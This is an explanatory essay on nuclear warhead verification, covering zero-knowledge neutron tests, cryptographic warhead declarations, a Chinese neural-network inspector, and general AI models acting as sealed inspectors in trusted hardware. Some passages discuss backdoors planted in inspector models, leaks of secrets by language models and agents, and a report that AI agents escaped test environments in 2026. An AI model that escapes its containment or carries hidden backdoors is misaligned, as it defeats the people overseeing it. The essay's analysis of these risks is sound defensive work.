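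An early version worked on real plutonium, though as an oxide rather than a weapon part. Marleau, Krentz-Wee and Schuster (2018), in *Proof of concept demonstration of CONFIDANTE*, placed plutonium dioxide hemispheres on opposite sides of the mask. They needed 25 hours of data to confirm that two hemispheres matched, and 15 hours to detect a mismatch when they turned one by 90 degrees.

In December 2025, Sweany, Marleau and colleagues published a demonstration that used simpler equipment and no weapon material, in *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement*. The electronics were little more than a counter with two alarms, one for counts that are too high and one for those too low. The team moved two matched radioactive sources in circles to imitate ring-shaped objects. Matching rings had a radius of 5, 10 or 15 centimetres. To create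 a mismatch, the team made one ring 2 centimetres wider.

Over twenty trials, mismatched rings set off the alarms about as often as the team's model had predicted, and the team judged the alarm rates high enough to encourage a host to comply. But twenty trials are too few to measure rare errors, because even a device that made no mistakes in them could plausibly have a true error rate as high as 14%. The measurements may become faster, since the designers of a related gamma-ray version aimed for a useful answer within an hour.

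The test closest to a real inspection took place in August 2025 at Pantex, the Texas plant where the United States assembles and dismantles its warheads. The Sandia team measured two "nuclear explosive-like assemblies", which consist of a weapon's nuclear package without the high explosive or electrical parts. Marleau reports that the neutron and gamma-ray measurements each confirmed a match and revealed a mismatch. But if the team had no identical pair, it planned to measure one object twice and compare the results. That would be an easier test than comparing two warheads that were built separately and aged in different places.

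### The reference has to be genuine

All these methods show that items match each other. In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a review of the 2014 protocol, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia noted that all the items a host declares could match and still be the equivalent of empty containers. Someone has to establish by other means that at least one of them is a warhead.

The usual answer, as with other template checks, is to take the reference from a randomly chosen missile at an operational base. Hecla and Danagoulian suggest comparing warheads from several missiles, which makes it much harder for a host to pass off a fake as the reference. If the inspecting state picks five missiles at random from a large force, the host would need fakes on 87% of its missiles to have an even chance that all five carry fakes, which would mean giving up most of its deterrent.

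The answer doesn't work for a type of warhead that sits in storage and never goes on a missile, because no deployed example exists to serve as a reference. Many of Russia's shorter-range weapons may be in this position. The two sides also have to guard the reference for as long as the inspections continue, because under the 2014 protocol it must be present at each one. With Sandia's method, if item A matches item B and B matches item C, a later check that A is genuine covers all three, provided nobody has swapped them in the meantime. Vavrek and colleagues say that a complete solution will require classified knowledge of how a country handles its stockpile, which academic researchers do not have.

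### What a failed check gives away

The secrecy holds only if the items match and everyone follows the procedure correctly. If the beam fails to come on, the detectors contain only the preload, and anyone who counts the bubbles gets a negative image of the warhead. If the warhead is slightly out of position, its edges show up as lines of high and low counts. Marleau and colleagues saw this kind of leak with the plutonium hemispheres. After 48 hours of mismatched data, they could reconstruct an image showing where one object had more plutonium than the other.

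This risk gives the host another reason not to cheat, but it also punishes honest mistakes and makes the equipment hard to test. An inspecting state will want to see the device reject a fake before relying on it, but according to the Sandia reviewers, rejecting a fake would probably reveal part of the preload.

They also warn that information can leak more slowly, over repeated checks. Suppose the beam always delivers 1% too few neutrons. In the example with N at 5,000, the detector behind the dense centre would average 4,980 bubbles and the one behind the thin edge 4,958. In a single check, this difference of 22 is hidden by noise, which has a standard deviation of about 100. If the inspecting state averages 400 checks, the noise falls to 5 and the difference stands out, even though every warhead passed.

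One remedy is to shuffle the detectors before anyone counts the bubbles. Inspectors could still see that some counts were wrong, but not where in the warhead they came from. Another is to let the host look at the results first and withhold any that went wrong, but then it could withhold evidence of cheating too. In the procedure behind the December 2025 demonstration, the inspectors never see the counts, only whether an alarm has gone off. This puts a small information barrier back between the inspectors and the measurement, although a counter with two alarms is much easier to authenticate than a computer.

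Cryptographers deal with occasional errors by repeating the test, which takes a computer seconds but would take hours with warheads. At 40 minutes of exposure per round, as in the 2016 experiment, 16 rounds would take nearly 11 hours, plus the time the host needs to prepare fresh detectors. The reviewers doubted that inspectors could make many more than tens of measurements per object.

### One narrow question

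Even a perfect version of these methods would only establish whether two objects match within a tolerance that the two sides have negotiated. The tolerance has to allow for slight differences among genuine warheads due to manufacturing or age, and a host could try to pass off a fake that falls within it. Inspectors also learn nothing from a match about warheads the host never presented.

Governments have wanted much more than this from inspectors. Deciding whether a tremor in the Soviet Union was a nuclear test required judgement, because matching it against a reference object could not have settled the question. Most of the work proposed for AI inspectors requires similar judgement. The zero-knowledge methods avoid the need for it, which makes them easier to trust than an AI model but limits what they can do. A Chinese team has since tried to do without the template by using a neural network.

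A zero-knowledge proof may also fail to convince anyone but the verifier. In the cryptographic version, the verifier cannot use the record to persuade others, because he could have made it all up himself. Marleau and colleagues observe that governments usually need to show allies and other treaty members that a warhead passed and that the two sides did not collude.

### Sealed declarations

Comparing warheads doesn't reveal how many a state has or where it keeps them. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) proposes a way for states to declare this information without showing it.

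The United States and Russia already keep databases of their own warheads. Under the proposal, whenever a warhead moves or goes in for maintenance, the host adds an entry to its record. The host feeds the entry and a random number into a hash function, which produces a short string of characters, and sends the string to the other side. The recipient cannot work out the entry from the string. The host cannot replace the entry later, because it cannot find a different one that produces the same string. Cryptographers call such a string a commitment. Each commitment also builds on the previous one for the same warhead, which prevents the host from rewriting the warhead's history. Perry and Zhukov call the resulting chain a "Warhead Passport".

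A sealed envelope could still contain a treaty violation, so the host attaches a zkSNARK, a short zero-knowledge proof that the other side's computer can check by itself. The proof might show that a warhead moved between two permitted sites without revealing which sites. The other side can also challenge the host to open selected envelopes, then compare the contents of each with satellite pictures or inspection results.

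Neither government is likely to trust the other's cryptography, so the system combines an American hash function with a Russian one. The seals stay secure as long as at least one of the hash functions is secure. Perry and Zhukov worked with a group at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, which showed a prototype to the State Department in 2023.

The exchange covers the whole declared stockpile and can reveal contradictions between a state's declarations at different times. But the proofs apply only to the database, which may not describe the actual warheads. Perry argues that a state has good reasons to keep its own records accurate, since losing track of a warhead is dangerous, and that foreign intelligence could expose a second, false set. This is fairly convincing for warheads that the host has declared. Suppose 50 of 1,500 entries give a false location. If the other side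 opens 30 envelopes at random and sends inspectors to check each one immediately, it has a 64% chance of finding at least one false entry. But if the host left 50 warheads out of the exchange, they have no envelopes, and the other side has to find them some other way.

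## China's neural-network warhead inspector

The methods that compare two warheads all need a reference item that both sides accept as genuine. In April 2025 four researchers at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a state-owned centre of nuclear weapons research, proposed replacing the reference with a neural network, a program that learns from labelled examples. *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm* (Lyu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that takes in a grid of neutron counts and outputs 1 for a real warhead or 0 for a fake. This AI inspector has one narrow task and so far exists only in simulations.

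### Distrust of information barriers

Lyu and colleagues don't think information barriers protect secrets well enough. They describe the barriers that British, American and Russian national laboratories developed as complicated systems that work only if each side believes the other hasn't hidden a backdoor, a secret function that leaks data or falsifies the answer. They also think the barriers rely too heavily on electronics, which someone could use to steal the measurements.

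American researchers have made the same complaint. In 2014 *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* called such barriers "at risk of tampering and snooping." Chinese and American specialists have also worked on the problem together. While at Princeton, Yan, from China's nuclear weapons academy, reviewed attribute and template systems with Glaser in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*. In 2017 Yan proposed scrambling a warhead's neutrons with a polyethylene wall and comparing the result with a template. Lyu and colleagues keep the wall but drop the template, partly because a template can verify only warheads of the same design.

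### The simulated set-up

The simulation begins with an americium-lithium source 30 centimetres from the warhead's centre. The source emits fairly slow neutrons, which readily split uranium-235, the isotope that makes a uranium bomb work, but rarely split uranium-238. This matters because the model warhead has 79 kilograms of depleted uranium, almost all of it uranium-238, around a 12-kilogram core of weapons-grade uranium.

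The splitting nuclei release faster neutrons, which reach a polyethylene plate 10 centimetres thick. The plate has 400 holes in a 20-by-20 grid, and polyethylene rods fill 60% of them. The rods deflect neutrons, so the pattern of filled holes changes where the neutrons land. An array of bubble detectors, the same non-electronic kind that the 2014 protocol used, sits behind the plate. The detectors do not register neutrons below 500 kiloelectronvolts, which excludes many of the neutrons that come directly from the source.

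Without the plate, the array shows a round object. The plate replaces that shape with an irregular pattern that depends on which holes the host filled, and the host keeps that arrangement secret.

Lyu and colleagues produced their training examples with a Monte Carlo simulation, which follows neutrons one at a time and selects what each one does at random, using known probabilities. They labelled every grid of counts 1 if the object held enough fissile material and 0 if not. During training, a program repeatedly compares the network's output with the label and adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the error.

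### From declaration to verdict

An inspection would go as follows:

1. The host declares data about its nuclear material.
2. The inspecting state builds computer models from the declaration while the host supervises.
3. The two sides run the simulations and train the network together.
4. They seal the trained program.
5. They jointly prepare numbered sets of rods and detectors. The inspecting state picks a set at random, and the host checks that the numbers match.
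6. The host arranges the rods in a random pattern of its own and sets up the detectors.
7. The inspecting state starts the neutron source.
8. The inspecting state enters the neutron counts into the program, which gives its verdict.

The two sides would repeat the test, and Lyu and colleagues expect the repetition to expose a cheat, as it does with Alice's cups and buckets. But Alice gets caught because she cannot predict Bob's choice. A fake warhead is the same object in every round, so if it passes the network's test once, it will probably pass again. Even if the rounds were independent, a fake with a 99% chance of passing each one would have an 85% chance of passing all 16.

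The host also chooses the pattern of holes, so it could cheat. Suppose the 160 holes nearest the middle receive 30% more neutrons than average, and a filled hole lets through 30% of what reaches it. A host that leaves only those holes open raises the total count by about 14% compared with a random pattern, enough to offset the loss of an eighth of the signal. As one remedy, the host could build several plates and let the inspecting state open all but one, as with the spare copies of a radiation detector.

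### Fakes and loose uranium

The model warhead comes from a simplified design that American and Soviet scientists published in 1990. Its core is 96.3% uranium-235. Lyu and colleagues plot results for two fakes, one with the enrichment (the share of uranium-235) cut to 49% and one with 4 kilograms of the core removed. They also simulated loose pieces of uranium with the same mass and enrichment as the real core or the less-enriched fake.

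| Object | Uranium-235 | Intended answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model warhead | 11.6 kg | 1 |
| Warhead with 4 kg of its core removed | 7.7 kg | 0 |
| Warhead with 49% enrichment | 5.9 kg | 0 |
| Loose pieces matching the real core | 11.6 kg | 1 |
| Loose pieces matching the 49% core | 5.9 kg | 0 |

The network is meant to accept the loose pieces in the fourth row. Lyu and colleagues take this as evidence that its output doesn't depend on the warhead's design and so protects it. But an output of 1 then shows only that the object contains enough fissile material of the right kind, not that it is a weapon. A host that had promised to scrap 100 warheads and had 1.2 tonnes of weapons-grade uranium to spare could present 100 boxes of uranium pieces and keep the warheads.

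That limit could be acceptable in some treaties, as it would have been under the American uranium offer of the 1960s. Verified dismantlement requires more. Huang, Zhu and colleagues, who work at Chinese weapons research institutions, write in *A Passive Method for the Detection of Explosives and Weapons-Grade Plutonium* that inspectors must identify both the nuclear material and the explosives before a warhead is taken apart. The model warhead contains 71 kilograms of explosive, but the network does not identify it. The network also tests only for uranium-235, so a plutonium weapon would need a different network and probably a different measurement.

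All the fakes that Lyu and colleagues describe contain too little uranium-235, and they report none with anything added to make up for the missing signal. A host could put a small neutron source inside an empty casing, since a bubble detector registers neutrons regardless of where they came from. Inspectors would catch this if they took a second measurement without their own source, but the procedure doesn't include one. Surrounding a smaller core with more beryllium, which reflects neutrons back into the uranium, might be harder to catch.

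### No error rate

Lyu and colleagues say that training should continue until the network's error rate meets the scheme's requirement, but they report neither the requirement nor the error rate they achieved. They also don't report how many examples they simulated, how large the network is or how long a measurement would take. Their evidence consists of plots in which real warheads and matching loose pieces look alike and the fakes look clearly weaker.

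Press reports were more definite than the Chinese paper and included two claims that are not in it. The Star's *China unveils world’s first AI nuke inspector*, a reprint from the *South China Morning Post*, reported "millions" of virtual components and "extremely high accuracy." TASS's *China unveils world’s first AI system to detect nuclear warheads* repeated both claims for Russian readers.

High accuracy on these fakes would be little evidence that the network could detect subtler cheating, because even the better of the two plotted fakes is missing a third of its uranium-235. A host that removed 1 kilogram from each of 1,000 cores would have a tonne of weapons-grade uranium, enough for 83 new cores. Nothing published indicates whether the network would detect the removal.

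It also isn't clear that the job needs a neural network. Lyu and colleagues observe that the fakes produce noticeably fewer neutrons, so a program that added up the counts and compared the total with a threshold might work as well, but they don't report trying one.

The paper's figures are inconsistent in places. The array has 256 detectors in one section and 1,024 in another, and the printed dimensions and density of the core imply 9.7 kilograms of uranium, while the table lists 12. These are probably slips, but they make the work hard to reproduce. Nobody has yet tested the scheme on real uranium. In a physical test, the detectors would be imperfect and the room would scatter neutrons in ways the simulation left out.

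### What the host gives away

Somebody has to enter a warhead's dimensions, materials and masses to simulate the neutrons leaving it. Lyu and colleagues say only that the host declares data about its nuclear material, and don't specify how much. If the declaration includes the real design, the inspecting state learns the secret before the inspection begins. They also tested other warhead designs, but could not publish those designs because they are secret. Under a treaty, a rival state might be helping to model designs like these.

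The host could declare only the uranium's mass and enrichment. That would protect the warhead's shape, but Science News' *Weapon inspection scheme would test for nukes but keep designs secret* lists the amount of weapons-grade uranium among the details that states keep confidential. Isotopic composition can also be sensitive. Hecla and Danagoulian note that plutonium's isotopic composition can affect a weapon's reliability and show how the material was produced. An ordinary attribute check would give away less, because it reveals only whether the mass is above a threshold.

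A third possibility is to train the network on a wide range of invented warheads, so the host declares almost nothing. The result with loose pieces is encouraging because it suggests the network doesn't need the exact shape. How much this would reduce accuracy is unknown.

The measurement may also leak information about the warhead. Lyu and colleagues fix the share of filled holes so that every pattern weakens the signal by about the same amount. The plate therefore hides where the neutrons came from much better than how many there were. The inspecting state holds the counts and can add them up. Suppose the array records 50,000 neutrons. Chance alone would shift that total by only about 0.4%, which corresponds to roughly 50 grams of uranium-235 if the count rises in proportion to the mass. The shape of the warhead and the materials around the core also affect the total, so a real estimate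 would be rougher. But the inspecting state would have helped run the simulations and could use them to work out which masses fit the total.

Repeated rounds also weaken the disguise. If the host uses a fresh random pattern each time, every hole is open 40% of the time, so averaging the rounds evens out the patterns and reveals the picture behind them. If a filled hole lets through 30% of the neutrons, the random filling makes the signal behind a single hole vary by about 59% in one round, but by only 15% when averaged over 16 rounds. In the simulation without a plate, the brightest detectors recorded nearly twice as many neutrons as the dimmest, so a blurred outline of the warhead would probably show. The host could use the same pattern every time, but then the inspecting state would learn little from the extra rounds.

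*A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) avoids this problem by also hiding the strength of the signal. The host puts a filter of secret composition in the beam and measures the reference warhead and the inspected item through it. When inspectors want to repeat the comparison from another angle, the host supplies a new filter, so that there are always more unknowns than measurements. The filter can weaken the signal by any amount because it affects both items equally. Lyu and colleagues' method has no template to compare with the inspected item, so their network has to rely directly on the strength of the signal, which the plate cannot disguise.

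### Does the computer need to be trusted?

Lyu and colleagues criticise Western information barriers for relying on electronics, but their own procedure also ends with a computer. Their criticism applies less to this computer because it sees only scrambled counts, which the inspecting state already has. The computer in an information barrier handles secret data, which a backdoor could leak. If the scrambled counts really are harmless, each side can run its own copy of the network on its own machine, and neither has to trust the other's hardware. The scheme's main advantage over a barrier therefore depends on how well the plate hides the warhead.

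The two sides would still have to trust the network itself, since someone might have planted a hidden behaviour in it during training. Joint training also lets the host study the network and look for fake warheads that it would accept. *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy* (2026) describes a different method, for checking very small nuclear tests, in which the inspecting state alone trains the model. Training is the only part of the method that this state fully controls. The host cannot practise against a model it has never seen, but it also has less reason to accept the model's results.

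### Neural networks on encrypted measurements

The Romanian physicists Turturica and Iancu (2023) had already combined neural networks with warhead verification in another way. In *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads*, they keep the template but encrypt the measurements, which the network processes without decrypting.

This is possible with homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with numbers it cannot read. As a toy example, suppose the host disguises 5 and 7 by adding a secret number K to each. Somebody else can add the disguised numbers and return 12 + 2K, and the host subtracts 2K to get 12. Real schemes use far stronger disguises that include random noise. The noise grows with every operation and would eventually swamp the answer, so the computer has to keep refreshing the encrypted numbers, which is very slow.

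The network has two identical branches, one for the reference warhead and one for the inspected item. Each branch reduces a measurement to a short list of features, and a final step calculates how similar the two lists are. The measurements were simulated gamma-ray spectra with peaks that identify particular isotopes. Turturica and Iancu trained the network on 100 randomly generated objects and then tested it on a published model of a Soviet warhead. A host would therefore not have to declare a real design for training, which is an advantage over the Chinese procedure. The comparison with a reference makes this easier because the network has to learn to detect differences rather than recognize warheads.

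On unencrypted data, the full network was right 93.8% of the time. It was too large to run on encrypted data, so for that test Turturica and Iancu cut the input from 900 points on the object and eight detectors to one point and one detector. The smaller network made no mistakes on 34 unencrypted comparisons. When they ran the same comparisons 16 times with encryption, accuracy fell to 93.4%. The encrypted network accepted no hoaxes but rejected 22.5% of the genuine warheads.

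These percentages imply ten genuine comparisons and 24 hoaxes in each run. Since the 16 runs reused the same 24 hoaxes, the result is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 12%. Wrongly rejecting more than a fifth of genuine warheads would also be a serious problem in a treaty, because each rejection looks like an accusation. Turturica and Iancu expect an alarm to prompt a more thorough search, which a host worried about spying wants to avoid. They blame the errors on the encryption software, which could handle only 7-bit numbers. Processing the test set took about 350 hours on a single processor thread, though faster software and special chips should shorten this a good deal.

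An independent organisation would own the network and run it on encrypted data. The host could submit only a limited number of test measurements, so it would have little chance to learn the network's weak points. Turturica and Iancu accept that a host with full access to the network could work out false spectra that deceive it, but they think most of those spectra would not correspond to any object that could be built. The Chinese procedure would give the host full access from the start.

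The detector and its electronics handle the raw spectrum before it is encrypted, and Turturica and Iancu assume that nobody has tampered with them. They also do not specify who holds the decryption key. If the host holds it, the inspecting state has to trust the host to report the decrypted verdict truthfully, but if the inspecting state holds it, that state can read the spectra. The two sides could split the key so that neither can decrypt anything alone, but then either could block a verdict it disliked.

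### Later responses

According to The Star, the Chinese team still has to persuade China's military that the system would not leak secrets, and persuade other countries, especially the United States, to give up older methods. *Development of Nuclear Science and Technology Enpowered by Artificial Intelligence*, the institute's later review of its own AI work, finds that existing large models are hard to interpret and need extensive, rigorous validation before anyone relies on them for critical nuclear tasks. It also reports a shortage of good training data.

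The main scientific response from abroad is a brief one from Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) at MIT and an American national laboratory. In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, they welcome the Chinese paper in one sentence as a sign of international engagement, then warn that methods that record whole spectra, including their own earlier ones, collect so much data that it is hard to prove nothing sensitive is in it.

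They removed the computer altogether rather than use a neural network. Their device has about 500 ordinary electrical parts, such as resistors and transistors, each large enough to X-ray or cut open. Pulses of neutrons pass through the object and travel about 2 metres to a detector, so slower neutrons arrive later. Uranium-235 absorbs neutrons of a particular energy, which arrive about 56 millionths of a second after the pulse. The circuit counts only neutrons that arrive around that time or in a second window, when uranium absorbs few, and shows the two totals on a row of lights. Raw detector signals pass through only 15 of the parts. A uranium foil of undisclosed thickness also disguises the two totals.

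Kowitt and colleagues tested the device on real uranium. The ratio between the two windows was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, a difference of six standard deviations. The samples were thin plates at opposite extremes of enrichment, and the team has not yet tested fakes with the right material in the wrong shape. Someone could still tamper with a part before delivery.

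The device still needs a reference warhead, which Lyu and colleagues set out to avoid. But if the total number of neutrons is enough to separate their real warheads from their fakes, a simple circuit of this kind could count the neutrons and light a lamp when the count exceeds an agreed threshold. Neither side would then have to trust a neural network.

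## A general AI model as a sealed inspector

Much of arms control depends on judgement, such as reading a factory's records and deciding whether it is making banned missiles. A circuit can count neutrons but can't make that kind of judgement, so the most ambitious proposal for an AI inspector uses a general-purpose model, like those behind chatbots. The model reads secret documents, logs or sensor data inside a sealed computer and answers one agreed question. The two sides then erase the computer's memory.

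*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) describes the general goal of enforcing rules about who can learn what, when, and what they can do with it. One of its examples is a bomb-sniffing dog, which can show that a bag is safe without revealing what is in it. With most evidence, it is harder to reveal only the fact in question. A driver who proves her age with a licence also shows everything else on the card, and she can't control what somebody does with a copy. A trusted third party can solve both problems, but then somebody has to watch the third party.

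They divide the goal into five parts, which fit an inspection well. The host wants nobody to see its files during the computation (input privacy) or reconstruct them from the answer (output privacy). The inspecting state wants proof that the files are genuine (input verification) and that the agreed computation took place (output verification). Both want a guarantee that neither can change the rules alone (flow governance).

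*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes using an AI model as the third party. In its simplest example, two people want to know who is richer without revealing what they own. They agree on a model, a prompt and the form of the inputs, and the computer can output only "first" or "second". In a harder example, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores its customers' data dangerously. The model reads the company's code and database and can answer only YES or NO.

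Ordinary cryptography can work out which of two people is richer without revealing their wealth, but it needs a formula, and nobody can write one for "stores data dangerously." A language model can run on encrypted data, but very slowly. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) cites reported times of hundreds of seconds per token, or word fragment. At 100 seconds each, 1,000 tokens of reasoning would take more than a day. Running the model in sealed hardware instead typically slows it by less than 7%.

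Inventors have a similar problem to host states. A buyer won't pay for an idea without seeing it, but after seeing it can use it without paying. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting AI agents for both sides examine the invention and bargain inside sealed hardware. According to *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026), which builds on the scheme, the hardware releases the invention and the commitment to pay together, and only if the agents reach a deal. Stephenson and colleagues also find that if an invention is worth more than the hardware can protect, the inventor should reveal only part of it. Many military secrets are probably that valuable. Arms control also differs because the inspecting state most wants to see more when the host fails the inspection, whereas an inventor whose deal falls through keeps the secret.

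### From the agreed question to the erased memory

Suppose a treaty allows a factory to complete 40 missiles a year. The host loads the factory's purchase orders, payroll, test records and gate-camera footage into the sealed computer, and the model has to decide whether the factory kept to the limit.

The two governments first agree on the model and the exact question. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that a ban on all AI outputs about cybersecurity may be easier to enforce than a ban on outputs used for offensive cyber operations, because the narrower ban needs a more sophisticated classifier. Similarly, "Did the factory complete 40 missiles or fewer?" is a better question than "Is the factory preparing to exceed the limit?" Both sides also need to examine the model, which in practice means using one whose internal numbers are public. Shumailov and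 colleagues note that making these numbers public makes the model easier to fool.

Next, the inspecting state needs to know that this model, and no other, is running. Duddu and He built a working system around a trusted execution environment, a part of a computer that encrypts its memory and shuts out all other software. The hardware holds a secret key, with which it signs a record of each answer:

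σ = Sign(Hash(question, files, model, answer), nonce)

The hash changes if any of the four items changes. The nonce is a random number that the inspecting state picks each time, so the host can't reuse last year's signed "yes". The inspecting state can check the signature without seeing the files, as long as the host has committed to their hash beforehand. But that state has to trust the chip's manufacturer, and Duddu and He do not try to defend against attacks that exploit physical side effects, which Shumailov and colleagues say include timing, power use and electromagnetic signals. In an inspection, the machine would sit in the host's building, where skilled engineers might also try to extract the key and forge a verdict.

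A second computer can reduce the dependence on one manufacturer. Language models make tiny rounding errors that vary with the hardware and software. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) reproduced these errors exactly on different types of Nvidia chip. A treaty could therefore require a second machine in the same sealed room to repeat the calculation and get an identical result. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper, recommends repeating calculations on several different systems. But Cankaya's result covers only Nvidia chips, and a rival would want one of the machines to come from another manufacturer.

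*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) explains that a zero-knowledge proof could also show that the agreed model produced the answer from a particular input. Such proofs take a lot of computation, though, and neither method can show that the model's answer was right.

Shumailov and colleagues say that Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips have no built-in way to ensure that they retain nothing, so operators have to isolate them and switch them off and on again to clear any remaining data. They also imagine a stricter version, in which the two sides X-ray the hardware, compare it with the blueprints and run it inside a metal cage that blocks radio signals. A treaty could go further and require the host to shred the machine while inspectors watch. The inspecting state could not examine that machine for tampering after that, so it would want spare copies, as with radiation detectors.

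### How much a verdict gives away

The information in an answer depends on how predictable it was. Suppose the inspecting state is 95% sure that the host complies. On average, a perfectly accurate verdict then carries

−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits

A clean verdict carries only 0.07 bits of information, because the inspecting state expected it, while a "violation" verdict carries 4.3 bits. A verdict must carry some information to be useful. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026) proves a minimum for the information revealed by accept-or-reject tests where both answers are equally likely to be correct. By its formula, a device that misses 10% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of compliant hosts must reveal at least 0.67 bits per decision.

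Leakage beyond this minimum grows quickly if the inspecting state can choose its own questions. It could ask, for example, whether a Soviet command bunker lay in the western half of the country, then whether it lay in the northern half of what remained, and so on. Twenty-five answers would locate the bunker to within one square kilometre, because the Soviet Union covered 22.4 million square kilometres and 2²⁵ is about 33.5 million.

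*Privacy Disclosure Control Benchmark (PDC-Bench)* (2026) similarly measures leaks of personal information by the logarithm of the number of possibilities left. On this scale, ten answers about the bunker would go 41% of the way to finding it. But they would rule out 99.9% of the country, leaving about 22,000 square kilometres, which reconnaissance satellites could search.

Small additions to a verdict can carry much more than the verdict itself:

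| What leaves the computer | Information it can carry |
|---|---|
| A yes or no, when the inspecting state is 95% sure of a yes | 0.29 bits on average |
| A yes or no at even odds | 1 bit |
| Yes, no or "cannot tell" | Up to 1.6 bits |
| A confidence score from 0 to 100 | Up to 6.7 bits |
| The second within an hour at which the answer appears | Up to 11.8 bits |
| Answers to 25 freely chosen yes-or-no questions | Up to 25 bits |
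| Ten words chosen from a list of 1,000 | Up to 100 bits |

The timing of the inspector's verdict can also leak information, which is easy to overlook. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a scheme for proving that an AI service ran the right model, lists what an observer can still learn despite the zero-knowledge proof, including the length of the model's hidden reasoning and the timing of its output. Duddu and He make their model generate the same number of tokens every time, so that a short answer takes as long as a long one. A treaty device could just release its verdict at a fixed time, such as noon the next day.

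Repeated inspections can leak information even if the questions never change. Daley warns that a series of harmless-looking confirmations could reveal the pace of a laboratory's experiments, especially when combined with satellite pictures and hiring records. He wants monitoring to have "filterability", meaning that the host can separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and check what the other side collected. He cites recent work on minimal disclosure that measured and reduced leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks, but in his view this work does not show that a whole treaty system could withstand a hostile state.

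Engineers can test for this kind of leakage by picking a secret that has nothing to do with the treaty and checking whether the model's answers help anyone guess it. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) frames this test as a game in which an adversary asks a model permitted questions and tries to infer a hidden yes-or-no fact from its innocuous replies. *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) distinguishes finding one prompt that leaks from certifying that leakage stays within a limit for every permitted prompt. The host needs certification, which is much easier if the treaty permits only one question.

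### Models that can write freely

The hardware has to limit the output, because current models are poor at keeping secrets. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026) gave models a secret word and asked them to write something unrelated. Many of the most capable models put more than 20% of their secret words directly into the text. Subtler traces in themes and imagery let a guesser identify the secret up to 79% of the time. When the models were told to avoid anything connected with the secret, most avoided it so carefully that the omission was a clue. Short jokes gave away almost nothing, which is encouraging for a device that can output only one word.

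Leakage rates vary widely among agents that use software on somebody's behalf. UKP Lab, a German research group, compared agents that completed more than 75% of their tasks and found rates from 14.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 98.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Agents can also leak information outside their final answers. *AgentLeak* (2026) describes a medical scheduling agent that returned a harmless appointment confirmation but put patient data in a message to another agent. A sealed inspector made up of several models would therefore need a seal around all of them.

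Duddu and He let their models answer in ordinary sentences, so they had to train them to resist questions designed to extract secrets. They also added a second model to check each answer and a third to rewrite any that revealed a secret. They report negligible leakage and a loss of less than six percentage points on unrelated tasks. But they used the same type of model, Qwen3-8B, to check the answers and to judge whether anything had leaked. Both steps might have missed a leak that Qwen3-8B couldn't recognise, so a host with nuclear secrets should prefer a one-word output.

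Even one word can carry a hidden signal if somebody has planted a backdoor in the model, but sending one bit through a false "violation" would be conspicuous and have serious consequences. The model must also be unable to act outside its task. In 2026 AI agents escaped from test environments that their developers had thought secure. A sealed inspector should therefore have no network connection, rather than one it is instructed not to use.

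### Are the files genuine?

Even a perfect model will clear a cheating host if the host gives it false records. Duddu and He's signature shows which files the model read, but not whether they are true. The missile factory could keep a second set of books, or leave one production line out of the records.

The working paper on AI compute verification suggests that the host commit to its records in advance and that checkers then sample them at random. Like the sealed warhead declarations, the records may be false from the start, so people or sensors have to compare some of them with the factory itself.

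The host can also hide a few false records among many true ones. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) examines this tactic using files of 10 to 80 claims, a few of which an auditor checks at random. If two claims in a file of ten are false and the auditor checks five, the file has a 22% chance of passing. If the host adds 70 true claims and the auditor still checks five, the chance rises to 88%. An AI inspector could read all 80, which is one of its main advantages over a human team. But reading can only reveal contradictions between records. If somebody has to visit the factory to check each claim, the host can still hide false claims by adding true ones.

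*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, October 2026) proves a limit on how far cryptography can help with claims that depend on something outside the computer, such as a doctor's judgement or a laboratory test. For example, a drug company might want to prove to a partner that a secret molecule passes certain tests, without revealing the molecule's structure. The paper shows that no method can do this for every such claim, even if the partner has far more time than the original calculation took.

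Their proof uses an enormous table of random zeros and ones. Each row stands for a possible molecule and each column for a test, and the company claims that some row contains only zeros. Anyone can look up an entry, but only by naming its row. A dishonest company could pick a row at random, pretend that all its entries are zeros and otherwise behave as an honest company would. The partner can catch the lie only by looking up that row in the real table, so it has to learn which row the company means, and when the company is honest, that row is the secret.

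The result applies to methods that must work for every possible claim. It doesn't rule out specialised methods, such as the neutron comparison of two warheads, in which the physics of the measurement hides the secret. Chiesa and colleagues also offer a general solution, in which whoever makes the judgement or measurement signs each answer with a cryptographic key. The host can then prove that the signed answers support its claim without revealing anything else, but the inspecting state has to trust the signer, who sees the secret.

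At the missile factory, a sealed camera could sign its footage, or a scale could sign each weight. This would prevent the host from changing the data later, but the host could still park a truck in front of the camera. If the staff had rigged the instrument, as in the 1967 American field test, a signature would only make the false number look more trustworthy.

### Text that misleads the model

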